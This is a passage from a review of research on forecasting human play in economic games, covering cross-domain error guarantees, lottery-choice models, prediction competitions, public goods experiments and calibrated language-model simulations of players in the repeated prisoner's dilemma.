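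Although 90% of the observed errors lie in this interval, the guaranteed chance of covering the new error is only 86%. Adding the new domain would give 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible pairs, and the observed ones make up 95.6% of them. Multiplying 90% by 95.6% gives 86%. In general, with n observed domains and r of them used for fitting, the guarantee is

(2τ − 1) × (n − r)/(n + 1)

where τ is the upper percentile, here 0.95. The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the errors.

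Nay and Vorobeychik's model draws on data from eight papers. If each paper counts as a domain and a researcher fits the model to one at a time, even the interval from the smallest to the largest observed error is guaranteed only a 7/9 (78%) chance of containing the error in a new domain. Fitting the model to seven papers and testing it on the eighth lowers that guarantee to 1/9.

### Choices between lotteries

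Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. They compared how well two economic models and two machine-learning methods predicted the guaranteed sum that a person values as highly as a lottery with two possible prizes.

Expected utility theory has one parameter here, for risk aversion. Cumulative prospect theory has four, which also account for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression gives more weight to lotteries similar to the new one.

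When fitted and tested on the same group of participants, each machine-learning method beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small over prospect theory, whose error was on average 1.06 times that of the random forest. For expected utility the ratio was 1.21. Across groups, the economic models did better:

| Method | 86% interval for the error, in dollars | 86% interval for the transfer shortfall |
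|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

The lower ends are similar, but the upper ends differ. The random forest predicted better than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs of domains. When it predicted worse, its error was sometimes much larger, up to 32 times that of prospect theory, whereas prospect theory was rarely much worse than the forest.

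The data do not support overfitting to the habits of one group of people as the explanation. Thirty of the groups came from a single study that used almost the same lotteries in 30 countries. When Andrews and colleagues fitted the methods in one of these countries and tested them in another, the methods' intervals for the dollar error were almost indistinguishable. When they instead made each domain a single lottery, with answers from all the countries, the economic models had an even larger advantage than in the main comparison.

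They conclude that the economic models extrapolate better to new lotteries, and illustrate this with an invented example. People value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility and a decision tree can both fit this one observation exactly. A new lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, because it relates a lottery's value to its prizes and probabilities. The tree predicts $3, because it was fitted to only that one value.

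The real data show the same pattern. In three of the groups, the lotteries all had the same two prizes and differed only in their probabilities. After fitting to one of these groups, the random forest's error on other groups averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times after fitting to any other group. Fitting to three groups at once also made the forest's errors less variable.

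For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this suggests that a good theory should help most when the rules are new, and that it may offer no advantage when only the people are new.

### From two players to four or ten

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger change in the rules, using two-player data to forecast cooperation in games with more players. The forecasts start from how likely a partner must be to use Grim before Grim earns more than Always Defect.

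In their games, each player learns only whether all the others cooperated. A player who cooperates earns $20 if all the others cooperate and $11 − X otherwise. A player who defects earns $20 + X if all the others cooperate and $11 otherwise. X was either $9 or $1, and δ was 3/4 in the main experiment.

If X = $9 and all the others use Grim, cooperating throughout earns an expected 20 × 4 = $80 and defecting earns 29 + 11 × 3 = $62, so Grim is better by $18. If even one of the others uses Always Defect, Grim is worse by $9. The two strategies are equally good if the chance that all the others use Grim is 9/(18 + 9) = 1/3. The same calculation for X = $1 gives a chance of 1/27.

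With more than two players, this is the chance that several people all cooperate. If each of three others independently uses Grim with probability p, the chance that all three do is p³. With X = $9, p must be 0.69, since 0.69³ is about 1/3. With X = $1, p must be 1/3.

Boczoń and colleagues chose the games so that a smaller X could exactly offset a larger group. Four players with X = $1 have the same break-even p as two players with X = $9, and ten players with X = $1 have the same p as four with X = $9. But if players expect the others to all make the same choice, only X matters.

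To turn p into a cooperation rate, they fitted a curve to experienced players' choices in 18 two-player games from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey. They then ran the new games with 252 participants at the University of Pittsburgh, each of whom played one version for 20 matches. The table compares the forecasts with cooperation in the last five matches.

| Players | X | Break-even p | First round: forecast | First round: observed | Later rounds: forecast | Later rounds: observed |
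|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 37% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 24% | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 50% | 79% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 24% | 36% | 16% | 19% |

For the three games with more than two players, the forecasts have an RMSE of 9 points in later rounds and 22 points in first rounds. The best constant forecast, which could be chosen only after seeing the results, would have had RMSEs of 16 and 31 points. The forecasts are therefore informative about games that are clearly outside the calibration data.

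Boczoń and colleagues reject the predicted cooperation levels for the four games taken together. In later rounds, the predictions are inaccurate only for the four-player game with X = $9, where cooperation almost disappeared. In 1,145 rounds played by groups of four, all four players cooperated only once. People who tried to cooperate therefore almost never saw the other three do the same, and the break-even measure does not take this into account.

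The predictions are less accurate for first moves. People opened with cooperation far more often in the four-player game with X = $1 than in the two-player game with the same break-even p. A failed attempt to cooperate costs only $1 in the four-player game, so many players may have tried it without much confidence that the others would cooperate.

The forecasts also depend heavily on the assumption that players expect the others to act independently. If players instead expected the others to act as one, the forecasts for later rounds would be 37%, 72% and 72% in the three larger games, with an RMSE of 41 points. Two-player data cannot help choose between these assumptions, because both give the same forecast when there is only one other player.

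Boczoń and colleagues also tried a four-player game with X = $9 in which two cooperators were enough for the group to succeed. Because not everyone has to cooperate, the players must work out who will cooperate and who will benefit without cooperating. The measure predicts less success than in the two-player game, and groups did succeed less often (26% of rounds compared with 36%). It also predicts less success than when all four must cooperate, which was wrong, because groups under that rule never succeeded in the matches compared.

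### Rules that the variables do not describe

A new game may also have a rule that the model cannot represent. When Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four chat before each match with X = $9, first-round cooperation rose from almost zero to at least 95%. The payoffs and δ were the same, so the model's forecast did not change. Chat did not sustain cooperation at δ = 1/2, where cooperation is only just an equilibrium. After chatting, 30% of players cooperated in the first round, but the cooperation rate in later rounds was only 4%.

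Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found a similar effect with an AI chatbot as the partner. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and 84% with a single exchange before each match. Any model that uses only the payoffs and δ must give both versions the same forecast, so it would miss at least one of them by at least 17.5 percentage points.

Nay and Vorobeychik's model does include imperfect observation, but all five of their noisy games come from one paper. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder left such games out, and say there are too few experiments even to establish whether ΔRD matters in them. Their learning model would probably need different responses for these games. At its fitted values, after one accidental defection, a cooperating pair has a 13% chance (0.355²) of both cooperating in the next round and a 42% chance (0.645²) of both defecting. People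 in noisy games look further back, so they may be more lenient than that after a long run of cooperation.

There is also little evidence about other populations. The experiments described here recruited students in New York, Los Angeles and Pittsburgh, among other places, and none of the forecasting tests evaluates predictions for a kind of participant excluded from the fitting data. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder cite a finding by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos that more intelligent groups cooperate more, and suggest that information about the participants could improve forecasts. Neither the learning model nor Nay and Vorobeychik's regression includes such information.

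### When structure misleads

The results on new groups of games and new lotteries support the idea that theory helps extrapolation, but they do not show that every theory helps. Models in which players learn which fixed strategy pays best have plenty of structure, yet they predicted worse than Lasso even on held-out sessions. Assuming that players expect the others to act as a single player is just as precise as assuming that they expect the others to act independently, but it led to forecasts that were more than four times as far off. A flexible method fitted to varied data may be safer than a theory whose central assumption is wrong.

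The theories in these comparisons also had an advantage that a new theory would lack. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, which supplied most of the sessions, had already shown that the sign of ΔRD is associated with high cooperation, so the choice of ΔRD was not independent of the test data. This objection applies less to the experiment with larger groups, because the curve used for its forecasts came entirely from two-player games.

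## What is gained when experiments are run for the purpose of prediction?

Researchers designed most of the experiments in the pooled prisoner's dilemma data to test particular hypotheses, so the data lack many combinations of rules. Researchers can instead define a space of possible games, draw many of them, and run them all with the same procedures. They can then test the fitted models' forecasts on new games from the same space.

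Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* that a study of one rule cannot show how much that rule matters compared with others. Pooling such studies doesn't solve the problem, because laboratories differ and researchers may not publish experiments that found no effect.

Studies that vary only one rule can also miss interactions between rules. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, longer games made punishment more beneficial only if the players could chat. A laboratory that varied the length without chat would find no such effect, while one that allowed chat would find it. The two results would seem to conflict, although both would be correct.

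### The choice prediction competitions

Erev and Roth's 1998 test of learning models used only 12 games. In *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games* (2010), Erev, Ert and Roth conclude that this was too few, because it is surprisingly easy to overfit learning data. They had by then started organising prediction competitions. They ran two large experiments on randomly drawn problems, published the results of one, and challenged other researchers to predict the results of the other. Entrants submitted computer programs with fixed parameters, so they could not adjust their models to the test data.

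*A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) reports on the earliest of these, which dealt with individual choices between a sure payment and a lottery. There were 60 problems for fitting and 60 for scoring, and 14 teams took part. The organisers collected the test data in May 2008 but did not look at the results until the day after the September deadline.

They translated each model's error into an equivalent number of observations (ENO). A model with an ENO of 10 predicts behaviour in a new problem about as accurately as an experiment on that problem with ten participants would. Let S² be the variance between people who face the same problem. If a forecaster uses the average of n participants to predict another participant, the expected squared error is S² + S²/n. The first term is there because people differ, and the second because an average of n people is imprecise.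 Setting this equal to the model's mean squared error for individuals and solving for n gives

ENO = S²/(MSE − S²)

In the version with 100 repeated choices per problem, the variance between participants (S²) was 0.0928, and the winning model's mean squared distance from the average of 20 participants was 0.0075. Sampling error in that average accounts for 0.0928/20 = 0.0046 of this distance, which leaves about 0.0029 as the model's own error. The model therefore predicted average behavior about as accurately as the average of 32 participants would (0.0928/32 = 0.0029).

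| Model of repeated choices | ENO |
|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline | 47.2 |
| Winning entry | 32.5 |
| Basic reinforcement learning | 4.3 |

The organisers' own baseline was not eligible to win, but it predicted better than any entry. Researchers can also use a model's equivalent number of observations (ENO) to combine its forecast with new data. If the model has an ENO of 32 participants and a pilot study has 16, the model's forecast should get two thirds of the weight.

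In a version where people read a description of each lottery, the organisers' best baseline had an ENO of 81 participants. Harvard students' intuitive forecasts had an ENO of less than two.

### Market entry games

The 2010 competition used games with four players. In each of 50 rounds, every player chose whether to enter a market or stay out. Entering paid

10 − k × E + G

where E is the number of entrants, k is a whole number from 2 to 7, and G is the outcome of a gamble that averages zero. Staying out paid a smaller random amount, also zero on average. If k is 5, two entrants break even on average, while three lose five points each. Participants did not know the formula, but after each round they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid.

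Erev, Ert and Roth ran 40 randomly drawn games with 120 students for the published data, and another 40 games with new participants for the test set. Entrants had to forecast the entry rate, the average payoff and how often players switched in each half of the game. The score was the average of the six mean squared errors, each divided by an estimate of its sampling variance, so a perfect model should score about 1.

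According to the organisers' announcement, *Results of Games 1st choice prediction competition* (2010), 22 teams submitted 25 models. The winners, from National Taiwan University, describe their model in *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games* (2011). Chen, Liu and colleagues started from the organisers' best baseline, in which a simulated player does one of three things in each round:

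- explores, by entering with a fixed probability
- repeats the last choice, which is more likely if recent payoffs were unsurprising
- picks the option that seems to have paid better, judging by its average over all past rounds and by a small sample of them

The winning model draws that small sample only from the last six rounds. This lowered the score on the test games from 1.174 to 1.015. But when Chen and colleagues fitted both models to the test games and predicted the original 40, the scores were 1.623 and 1.609. The lead almost disappeared, so even 40 test games may be too few to rank similar models reliably.

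The organisers concluded more broadly that models in which players rely on a few past experiences predict better than models that use running averages of payoffs. But they had deliberately chosen games in which fairness, reciprocity and reputation matter little. The winning model has no obvious way to represent a player who cooperates to influence a partner, so its success is not evidence that it would predict play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

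Extra complexity can also improve a model's predictions for randomly drawn test games without helping elsewhere. The runners-up, Gonzalez, Dutt and Lejarraga, submitted two versions of a memory-based model, described in *A Loser Can Be a Winner* (2011). One used the same three parameters for all four players, and the other gave each player separate values, twelve in total. The larger version did better in the competition (1.078 compared with 1.218). But when they applied both versions, without changing the parameter values, to 120 problems from the earlier competition on individual choices, the simpler one did better, with a total squared error of 0.021 compared with 0.025.

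They argue that the market entry competition was close to ordinary cross-validation, because both sets of games came from the same random procedure and both groups of students came from the same population. Their own test is only one comparison with a small difference, but the argument applies to any competition of this kind. Randomly drawn test games fairly sample the chosen space of games but don't test extrapolation beyond it.

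### Sampling public goods games

Alsobay and colleagues applied the same approach to a much larger set of rules. They studied public goods games, some of which let players pay to reduce each other's earnings. Such punishment usually raises contributions, but it costs both sides money, so the group may end up poorer.

They varied 14 design parameters:

| Type of rule | What varied |
|---|---|
| Basic structure | Group size (2–20), number of rounds (1–30), return on contributions, free choice of amount or all-or-nothing, money starting in the player's account or the common pool |
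| Communication and information | Chat, visibility of others' earnings, identity of those who punish or reward, knowledge of the game's length |
| Punishment and reward | Availability of each, strength of each, and the cost of using them |

Each experiment was a pair of games with the same rules, except that only one allowed punishment. The whole study covered 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants and 147,618 decisions.

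| | Learning games | Validation games |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 320 | 40 (20 pairs) |
| Groups in the analysis | 335 | 417 |
| Participants | 3,618 | 3,482 |
| Groups per condition | Generally one | 8–12 |
| How conditions were chosen | Sobol sequence | At random |

A Sobol sequence places each new point in a gap left by the earlier ones. The points are therefore still fairly evenly spread when an experiment stops early, which was useful because the money ran out before the planned sequence was complete.

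In the validation games, punishment raised contributions from 74% to 82% of what players could give, but its effect on earnings varied greatly. On a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everyone contributes everything, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The average effect would therefore be a poor guide to the effect in a particular game.

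Some outcomes would have been hard for any model to foresee. In one learning game, 15 players used the chat to organise a ring in which they spent all their coins on rewarding each other, and they earned 27 times what full cooperation without rewards would have paid. Alsobay and colleagues excluded this game as an outlier.

### Forecasting twenty new settings

The task was to predict a group's efficiency when punishment is allowed. Efficiency here means the group's total earnings divided by what it would earn if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished or rewarded.

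The most accurate model was an elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients b to minimise

sum of squared errors + λ₁ × Σ|b| + λ₂ × Σb²

The λ₁ term can set weak coefficients to exactly zero, as in the Lasso method used on the prisoner's dilemma data. The λ₂ term shrinks coefficients more evenly, which helps when several variables carry similar information. Alsobay and colleagues chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation within the learning games.

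The regression has 105 coefficients, one for each of the 14 inputs and one for each of the 91 interactions between pairs of inputs. The learning data contain only 150 complete pairs of games, so without penalties the regression would overfit badly.

The measure of accuracy is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecasts)/(sum of squared errors of a constant forecast)

The constant is the average efficiency with punishment in the learning games. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for the constant, and negative for a forecast worse than the constant. In the table, the R² values for the random forest, neural network and boosted trees are calculated from the reported errors.

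| Forecast | R² | RMSE as a share of the constant's |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.53 | 69% |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.38 | 79% |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 82% |
| Neural network | 0.23 | 88% |
| Boosted trees | 0.08 | 96% |
| Average of 500 laypeople | 0.05 | 98% |
| Average of 53 experts | 0.02 | 99% |

None of the 553 people individually beat the elastic net either. The more flexible machine-learning methods did worse than an ordinary regression, probably because 150 pairs of games is a small dataset for them. The neural network was also unstable. Its RMSE rose by almost half when Alsobay and colleagues used a stricter rule for excluding games with dropouts, while the elastic net's rose by 3%.

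Both the models and the people were given the efficiency of the matching game without punishment, as well as the rules. A manager who can observe how a group behaves now and wants to know whether to introduce punishment would have the same kind of information, but it makes prediction easier than it would be from the rules alone. An equivalent task for the prisoner's dilemma would be to forecast cooperation in a game with a random ending after seeing the same payoffs played for a fixed number of rounds.

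This extra information also affects what an R² of 0.53 means. If punishment never changed anything, a forecaster who knew nothing about the effects of the rules could score almost 1 by copying the result of the game without punishment. R² measures improvement over a constant forecast, which ignores that result, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the result and how much from the rules.

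There is other evidence that the rules contributed to the predictions. When Alsobay and colleagues randomly shuffled the chat variable among the validation games, the elastic net's error rose by 60%. Shuffling where the money started raised it by 18%, and shuffling the number of rounds raised it by 11.5%. Shuffling the strength of punishment relative to its cost made almost no difference, although researchers have studied that variable extensively.

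### One run of many games, or many runs of a few?

As with the pooled data, running a new game adds more information about the effects of the rules than having another group play an old one. This is a reason to run each learning game only once, even though a single group can behave unusually.

Suppose that games differ from the regression's pattern by 10 percentage points for unrecorded reasons, and that groups playing the same game differ by 12 points, roughly the spread between prisoner's dilemma sessions with the same rules. With G games and m groups in each, the variance of an estimated effect is proportional to

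(10² + 12²/m)/G

With 320 groups, running 320 games once each gives 0.76, and running 32 games ten times each gives 3.58. The standard error of the second design is more than twice as large.

Single runs do have a drawback when the result of one game helps to predict another. In the learning data, the efficiency without punishment generally came from one group, so it was a noisy measure of what usually happens in that game. Such noise pulls a regression coefficient towards zero, so the elastic net probably gave this input too little weight in the validation games, where it was an average over 8 to 12 groups.

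Repetition is more useful for measuring how accurate a forecast is. With the numbers above, a model that misses the true average by 10 points would seem to miss by about 16 if one group played each test game, and by about 11 if ten groups did. Repeated runs also show whether punishment really helped in a particular setting. But more test settings would help more than extra groups in the same settings when deciding which of two forecasts is better, because noise adds the same amount, on average, to both forecasts' squared errors.

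### What twenty settings and 553 people can show

The comparison between the elastic net and human forecasters is uncertain because there were only twenty test settings. The RMSE of the experts' average forecast was 2.0 higher than the elastic net's. For reference, the constant forecast's RMSE was 6.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the experts and the elastic net runs from −0.10 to 3.71, which just includes zero. The corresponding interval for laypeople runs from 0.03 to 3.86.

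None of the 553 people beat the elastic net, but they all forecast the same twenty settings, so this result does not remove the uncertainty shown by these intervals. If those settings happened to suit the elastic net, it would have had an advantage over everyone. Adding more forecasters would not reduce that uncertainty.

The experts also included few specialists in public goods games. Alsobay and colleagues had directly contacted only six of the 53, all of whom had written papers on these games. The other 47 came from a platform where social scientists forecast research results. The experts were unpaid, while laypeople could earn up to $10 for accuracy. The study gives good reason to doubt that social scientists in general can combine 14 rules in their heads, but it included too few specialists to measure how well they would do.

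Alsobay and colleagues registered the validation settings before running them, and the models' forecasts before collecting forecasts from people. They could not register the exact forecasts before running the validation games, because the models needed the results of the games without punishment. They acknowledge that registering the whole fitting procedure in advance would have been stricter.

All the participants came from two online platforms, and the validation settings came from the same ranges as the learning games. Alsobay and colleagues therefore expect both models and people to do worse with other populations.

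### How large could such a data set be?

Online experiments make it possible to collect data on thousands of games. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) generated 2,416 one-shot games with two players and two actions each, 17 times as many as in the largest earlier meta-analysis. The 4,900 participants made 93,460 decisions in total, and each played up to 20 games without learning the results.

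With this much data, a neural network predicted better than the leading theories. Zhu and colleagues measured each theory's completeness on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for the neural network. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model of players who make errors, dislike risk and assume that others choose at random scored 82%. When Zhu and colleagues used neural networks to vary that model's parameters from game to game, it scored 97%. The fitted values suggested that people respond less accurately to incentives in more complex games, a pattern that would be hard to find in a few dozen games.

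In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, machine learning has not clearly beaten the learning model at predicting average cooperation. Liang cautions that it might with more data. Results from one-shot games make that plausible but don't settle it, because people in those games had no history to respond to and no chance to learn.

Researchers have forecast play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma using archives with only about thirty different games each. Boczoń and colleagues did design an experiment to test forecasts, but its main part had only four games.

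Repeated games cost more to run because the same people must stay together for many rounds and play enough matches to gain experience, but a larger sample of games still seems feasible. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's sessions had about 16 participants each, so one session for each of 150 games would take about 2,400 people. That is slightly fewer than took part in all their sessions combined, and about a third of the number in the public goods experiment.

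The payoffs could not all vary independently, because each game must still be a prisoner's dilemma. Alsobay and colleagues faced a similar constraint, since the return on contributions has to be high enough for the group to gain from them. They drew the group size first and then chose the return from the range that size allowed. A researcher could likewise draw r2 first and then choose r1 from the values below it, while varying the continuation probability, noise and type of ending separately. Noise would then occur in both short and long games, and with both favourable and unfavourable payoffs, so its estimated effect would no longer depend on what else was unusual about a single laboratory.

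## Can language models predict play in new games from a few earlier ones?

A regression ignores any rule that its variables do not describe, such as whether players can chat. Researchers can instead give a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, the same instructions that participants in any game would see. They add a description of a person and ask what that person would choose. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a simulated group whose choices serve as the forecast.

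Models without any adjustment have often been poor stand-ins for people. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) describes an early test in which a model cooperated in 65.4% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people in a meta-analysis. Calibration here means choosing the descriptions, and how often to use each one, so that the simulated choices match human choices in a few games. The language model itself does not change. If P is the human distribution of choices and Pᵢ is the distribution that the model produces with description i, the researcher chooses weights wᵢ to minimise

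distance between P and Σ wᵢPᵢ

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. They do the same job as the coefficients in a regression, and they can overfit in the same way.

### One game for fitting, 1,500 for testing

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, started from a game that Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so a request suggests how many steps ahead a player thinks. Among 108 students, the most common requests were 17 (32%) and 18 (30%). GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, asked for 19 in 87% of trials when given no description to follow.

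Manning and Horton wrote ten descriptions of a person, most of which specify how many steps ahead the person thinks. Fitting the weights on these descriptions to the students' choices put 47% on a person who thinks one to three steps ahead and 34% on one who thinks zero to five steps ahead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between simulated and human choices fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

They also tested the same mix on two variants of the game with different payoffs. The divergence was 0.15 and 0.28, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for GPT-4o without descriptions. They then tried ten descriptions, each an instruction to always pick one particular number. The best mix of these matched the original game perfectly, but it predicted both variants worse than GPT-4o did without a description.

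For the main test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying six features, such as the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for earning it. Both players could earn the bonus in some games, but only one could in others. They drew 1,500 games at random and registered the forecasts before 4,500 online participants each played one game. After exclusions, the analysis covered 4,249 people and 1,490 games, about three people per game.

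Manning and Horton measured accuracy as a ratio. For each human choice, they divided the probability that the calibrated agents gave to it by the probability that another forecast gave to it. They averaged the logarithms of these ratios within each game and then over all games, and converted the result back into a ratio. A forecast that gives zero probability to something a person does would get an infinitely bad score, so they first mixed 20% random choice into every forecast except the cognitive hierarchy model's, which already includes random players.

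| Calibrated agents compared with | Average ratio | Games where the agents did better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without descriptions | 1.54 | 71.5% |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 | 64% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 62% |
| Equal probability for every number | 1.22 | |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, the simplest players choose at random, and players at each higher level choose the best response to a mix of players from all the levels below. Manning and Horton used a standard procedure to select one equilibrium in games that have several.

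Giving every number an equal probability, as in the last row, predicted better than unadjusted GPT-4o, the cognitive hierarchy model and equilibrium, so beating those three was easier than it sounds. Dividing the ratios gives factors of about 1.26, 1.21 and 1.13, respectively. The calibrated agents' ratio of 1.22 over equal probabilities means that, in a game with ten options, they typically gave about 12% probability to the number a person chose, instead of 10%. The number they rated most likely was right 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for a random guess.

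The registered plan did not include the comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because Manning and Horton fitted the agents to a closely related game but took the cognitive hierarchy model's parameter value from older experiments. Fitting that parameter to the same related game would have been a fairer test.

The average result holds for the whole family of 883,320 games, but not outside it. Each person made only one choice, before seeing what anyone else did, so the experiment tests predictions of initial play. It can't show whether simulated players would build up or lose cooperation with a partner as people do.

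In a second application, Manning and Horton fitted descriptions of social preferences to six games about dividing money, then forecast play in eight new three-player games. The average error fell only from 26 to 21 percentage points. People split fairly evenly between the two options in most of these games, so forecasting 50% every time might have done about as well.

### Profiles from earlier public goods games

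Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested predictions of repeated play, using the public goods experiment by Alsobay and colleagues. They based their descriptions on the records of earlier participants:

1. They listed 30 features of behaviour from the research literature, such as making promises about future contributions.
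2. A language model went through the records of 3,691 participants in 366 games. It scored each feature from 0 to 10 and cited the evidence, leaving out features that the record could not support.
3. A separate language model simulated 48 of these games using profiles from the other 318. Na and colleagues varied which features the profiles contained, and kept those that brought the results closer to the human ones.
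4. They tested the selected features on 250 games with new participants, under 40 designs that were not among the 366.

The most useful feature was withdrawal after adverse behaviour by peers, meaning how sharply a player cuts contributions after others free-ride or cause conflict.

The outcome is the group's efficiency, from 0 with no contributions to 1 with full contributions. For each design, Na and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human results. This is the average amount by which the simulated results would have to move to turn their distribution into the human one. They averaged the distances over the designs to get D, and converted it into a score:

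score = 100 × (D_reference − D)/(D_reference − D_human)

D_reference is the distance for an uninformed forecast, which here is the efficiency expected if players contributed random amounts. D_human is the typical distance between two human samples of the same size. For example, if D_reference were 0.30 and D_human were 0.10, a simulation with a distance of 0.17 would score 65. A score of 100 means the simulation is about as close to the human results as a second human sample, and a negative score means it is worse than the uninformed forecast.

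Na and colleagues repeated the procedure for a bargaining game with three players and for the games from Manning and Horton's experiment:

| Description | Public goods | Bargaining | Number requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Best two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| All features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |

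Without a profile, the public goods simulations were no better than assuming random contributions. The single feature improved the score by 66.5 points, with a 95% interval from 42.3 to 79.5. Its small lead over the complete profile could be due to chance. General-purpose personas, which came from surveys and demographic data on other people, helped much less.

Part of the gain may come from the fact that Na and colleagues drew profiles only from earlier games with the same options for chat, rewards and punishment as the new game. Forecasting each new game directly from the human results of those matching games, without a language model, would help test this. The main comparison includes only language-model simulations, so it does not show whether simulations using the profiles would predict better than the elastic net that Alsobay and colleagues fitted to data from the same experiment.

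Profiles from one type of game did not reliably improve simulations of another. When Na and colleagues used the best feature from the number-request games to simulate public goods games, the score was −68.0, far below the score without a profile. Public goods profiles, however, improved the simulation of number requests. One possible reason for the difference is that a long record of group play reveals more about a person than a single number does.

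The best features also changed when Na and colleagues used different language models. A feature's success may therefore reflect what a particular model can use rather than what drives people's behaviour. To forecast the repeated prisoner's dilemma this way, researchers would need records from similar games and would have to select features again for each new model.

### Simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

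In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) ran the test closest to Nay and Vorobeychik's. They had six language models play games from Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, which supplied eight of the thirty games. They did not calibrate the models to human data.

| Game | People | All six models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10% | 16% | 0–38% |
| Random ending, δ = 0 | 9% | 33% | 0–100% |
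| Exactly two rounds | 10% | 21% | 0–38% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 24% | 2–47% |
| Random ending, δ = 1/2 | 27% | 38% | 2–100% |
| Random ending, δ = 3/4 | 38% | 38% | 1–99% |

In the four games with more than one possible round, the pooled cooperation rate for all six models misses the human rate by 8 percentage points (RMSE). This error is small because models that nearly always cooperate cancel out models that nearly always defect. Individually, the models miss by 14 to 48 points. A constant forecast of 41%, the average cooperation rate over Nay and Vorobeychik's thirty games, would miss by about 20 points, and only DeepSeek-V3 clearly does better than that.

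The models also failed to reproduce the effect of a longer game. Raising δ from 1/2 to 3/4 increased human cooperation by 10 points but barely changed the models' pooled rate. The human figures seem to combine Dal Bó's two payoff tables, while the models played only the first, but this difference is too small to explain such large errors. All six models are from 2024 or early 2025. Much stronger ones now exist, but greater ability does not necessarily make a model play more like a person. The two models that came closest to constant defection, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were both designed for step-by-step reasoning.

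*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who played 100 rounds. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. None of the models showed a drop of that size. Qwen always cooperated in both conditions, Gemma went from 93% to 88%, and Phi rose from 28% to 50%.

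Gao and Raffo used only one payoff table and did not calibrate the models, and each result seems to come from a single run of 100 rounds. They simulated changing partners by telling a model that its opponent would change and pairing it with a model that had no memory. The results therefore describe the default behaviour of five small models and do not show what calibration could achieve.

Choosing the model that best matches human data is a simple form of calibration. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tried nine open models in a game where each player chooses one move to play against all their neighbours in a network. They selected a Llama 4 model because its cooperation was closest to that of people on a regular grid. The model reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling off,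 with errors of 8 to 11 points per round across four versions of the experiment. Its performance on the grid is partly due to selection, since they had used those human data to choose it.

Fine-tuning a language model on human choices does not guarantee good simulations either. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. In a task where people chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, Centaur predicted their next choices about as well as a specialised model when given their real histories, but it was less successful at generating human-like behaviour on its own. A prisoner's dilemma that nobody has played yet has no real histories, so a model would have to simulate play without them.

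None of these studies compares a language model with Nay and Vorobeychik's regression or Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's learning model on the same held-out games. A fair comparison would calibrate all three on the same experiments, hold out all games from one laboratory at a time, and simulate whole sessions from the rules alone. It should include some games whose rules allow features such as chat, where a language model could have an advantage.

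### Published results in the training data

A language model's training data may include the results it is supposed to predict. This is a serious problem for Nay and Vorobeychik's thirty games, which all come from papers published by 2012. Renaming the choices, as Gao and Raffo did with "blue" and "yellow", hides the name of the game, but the payoff table may still match one in the training data.

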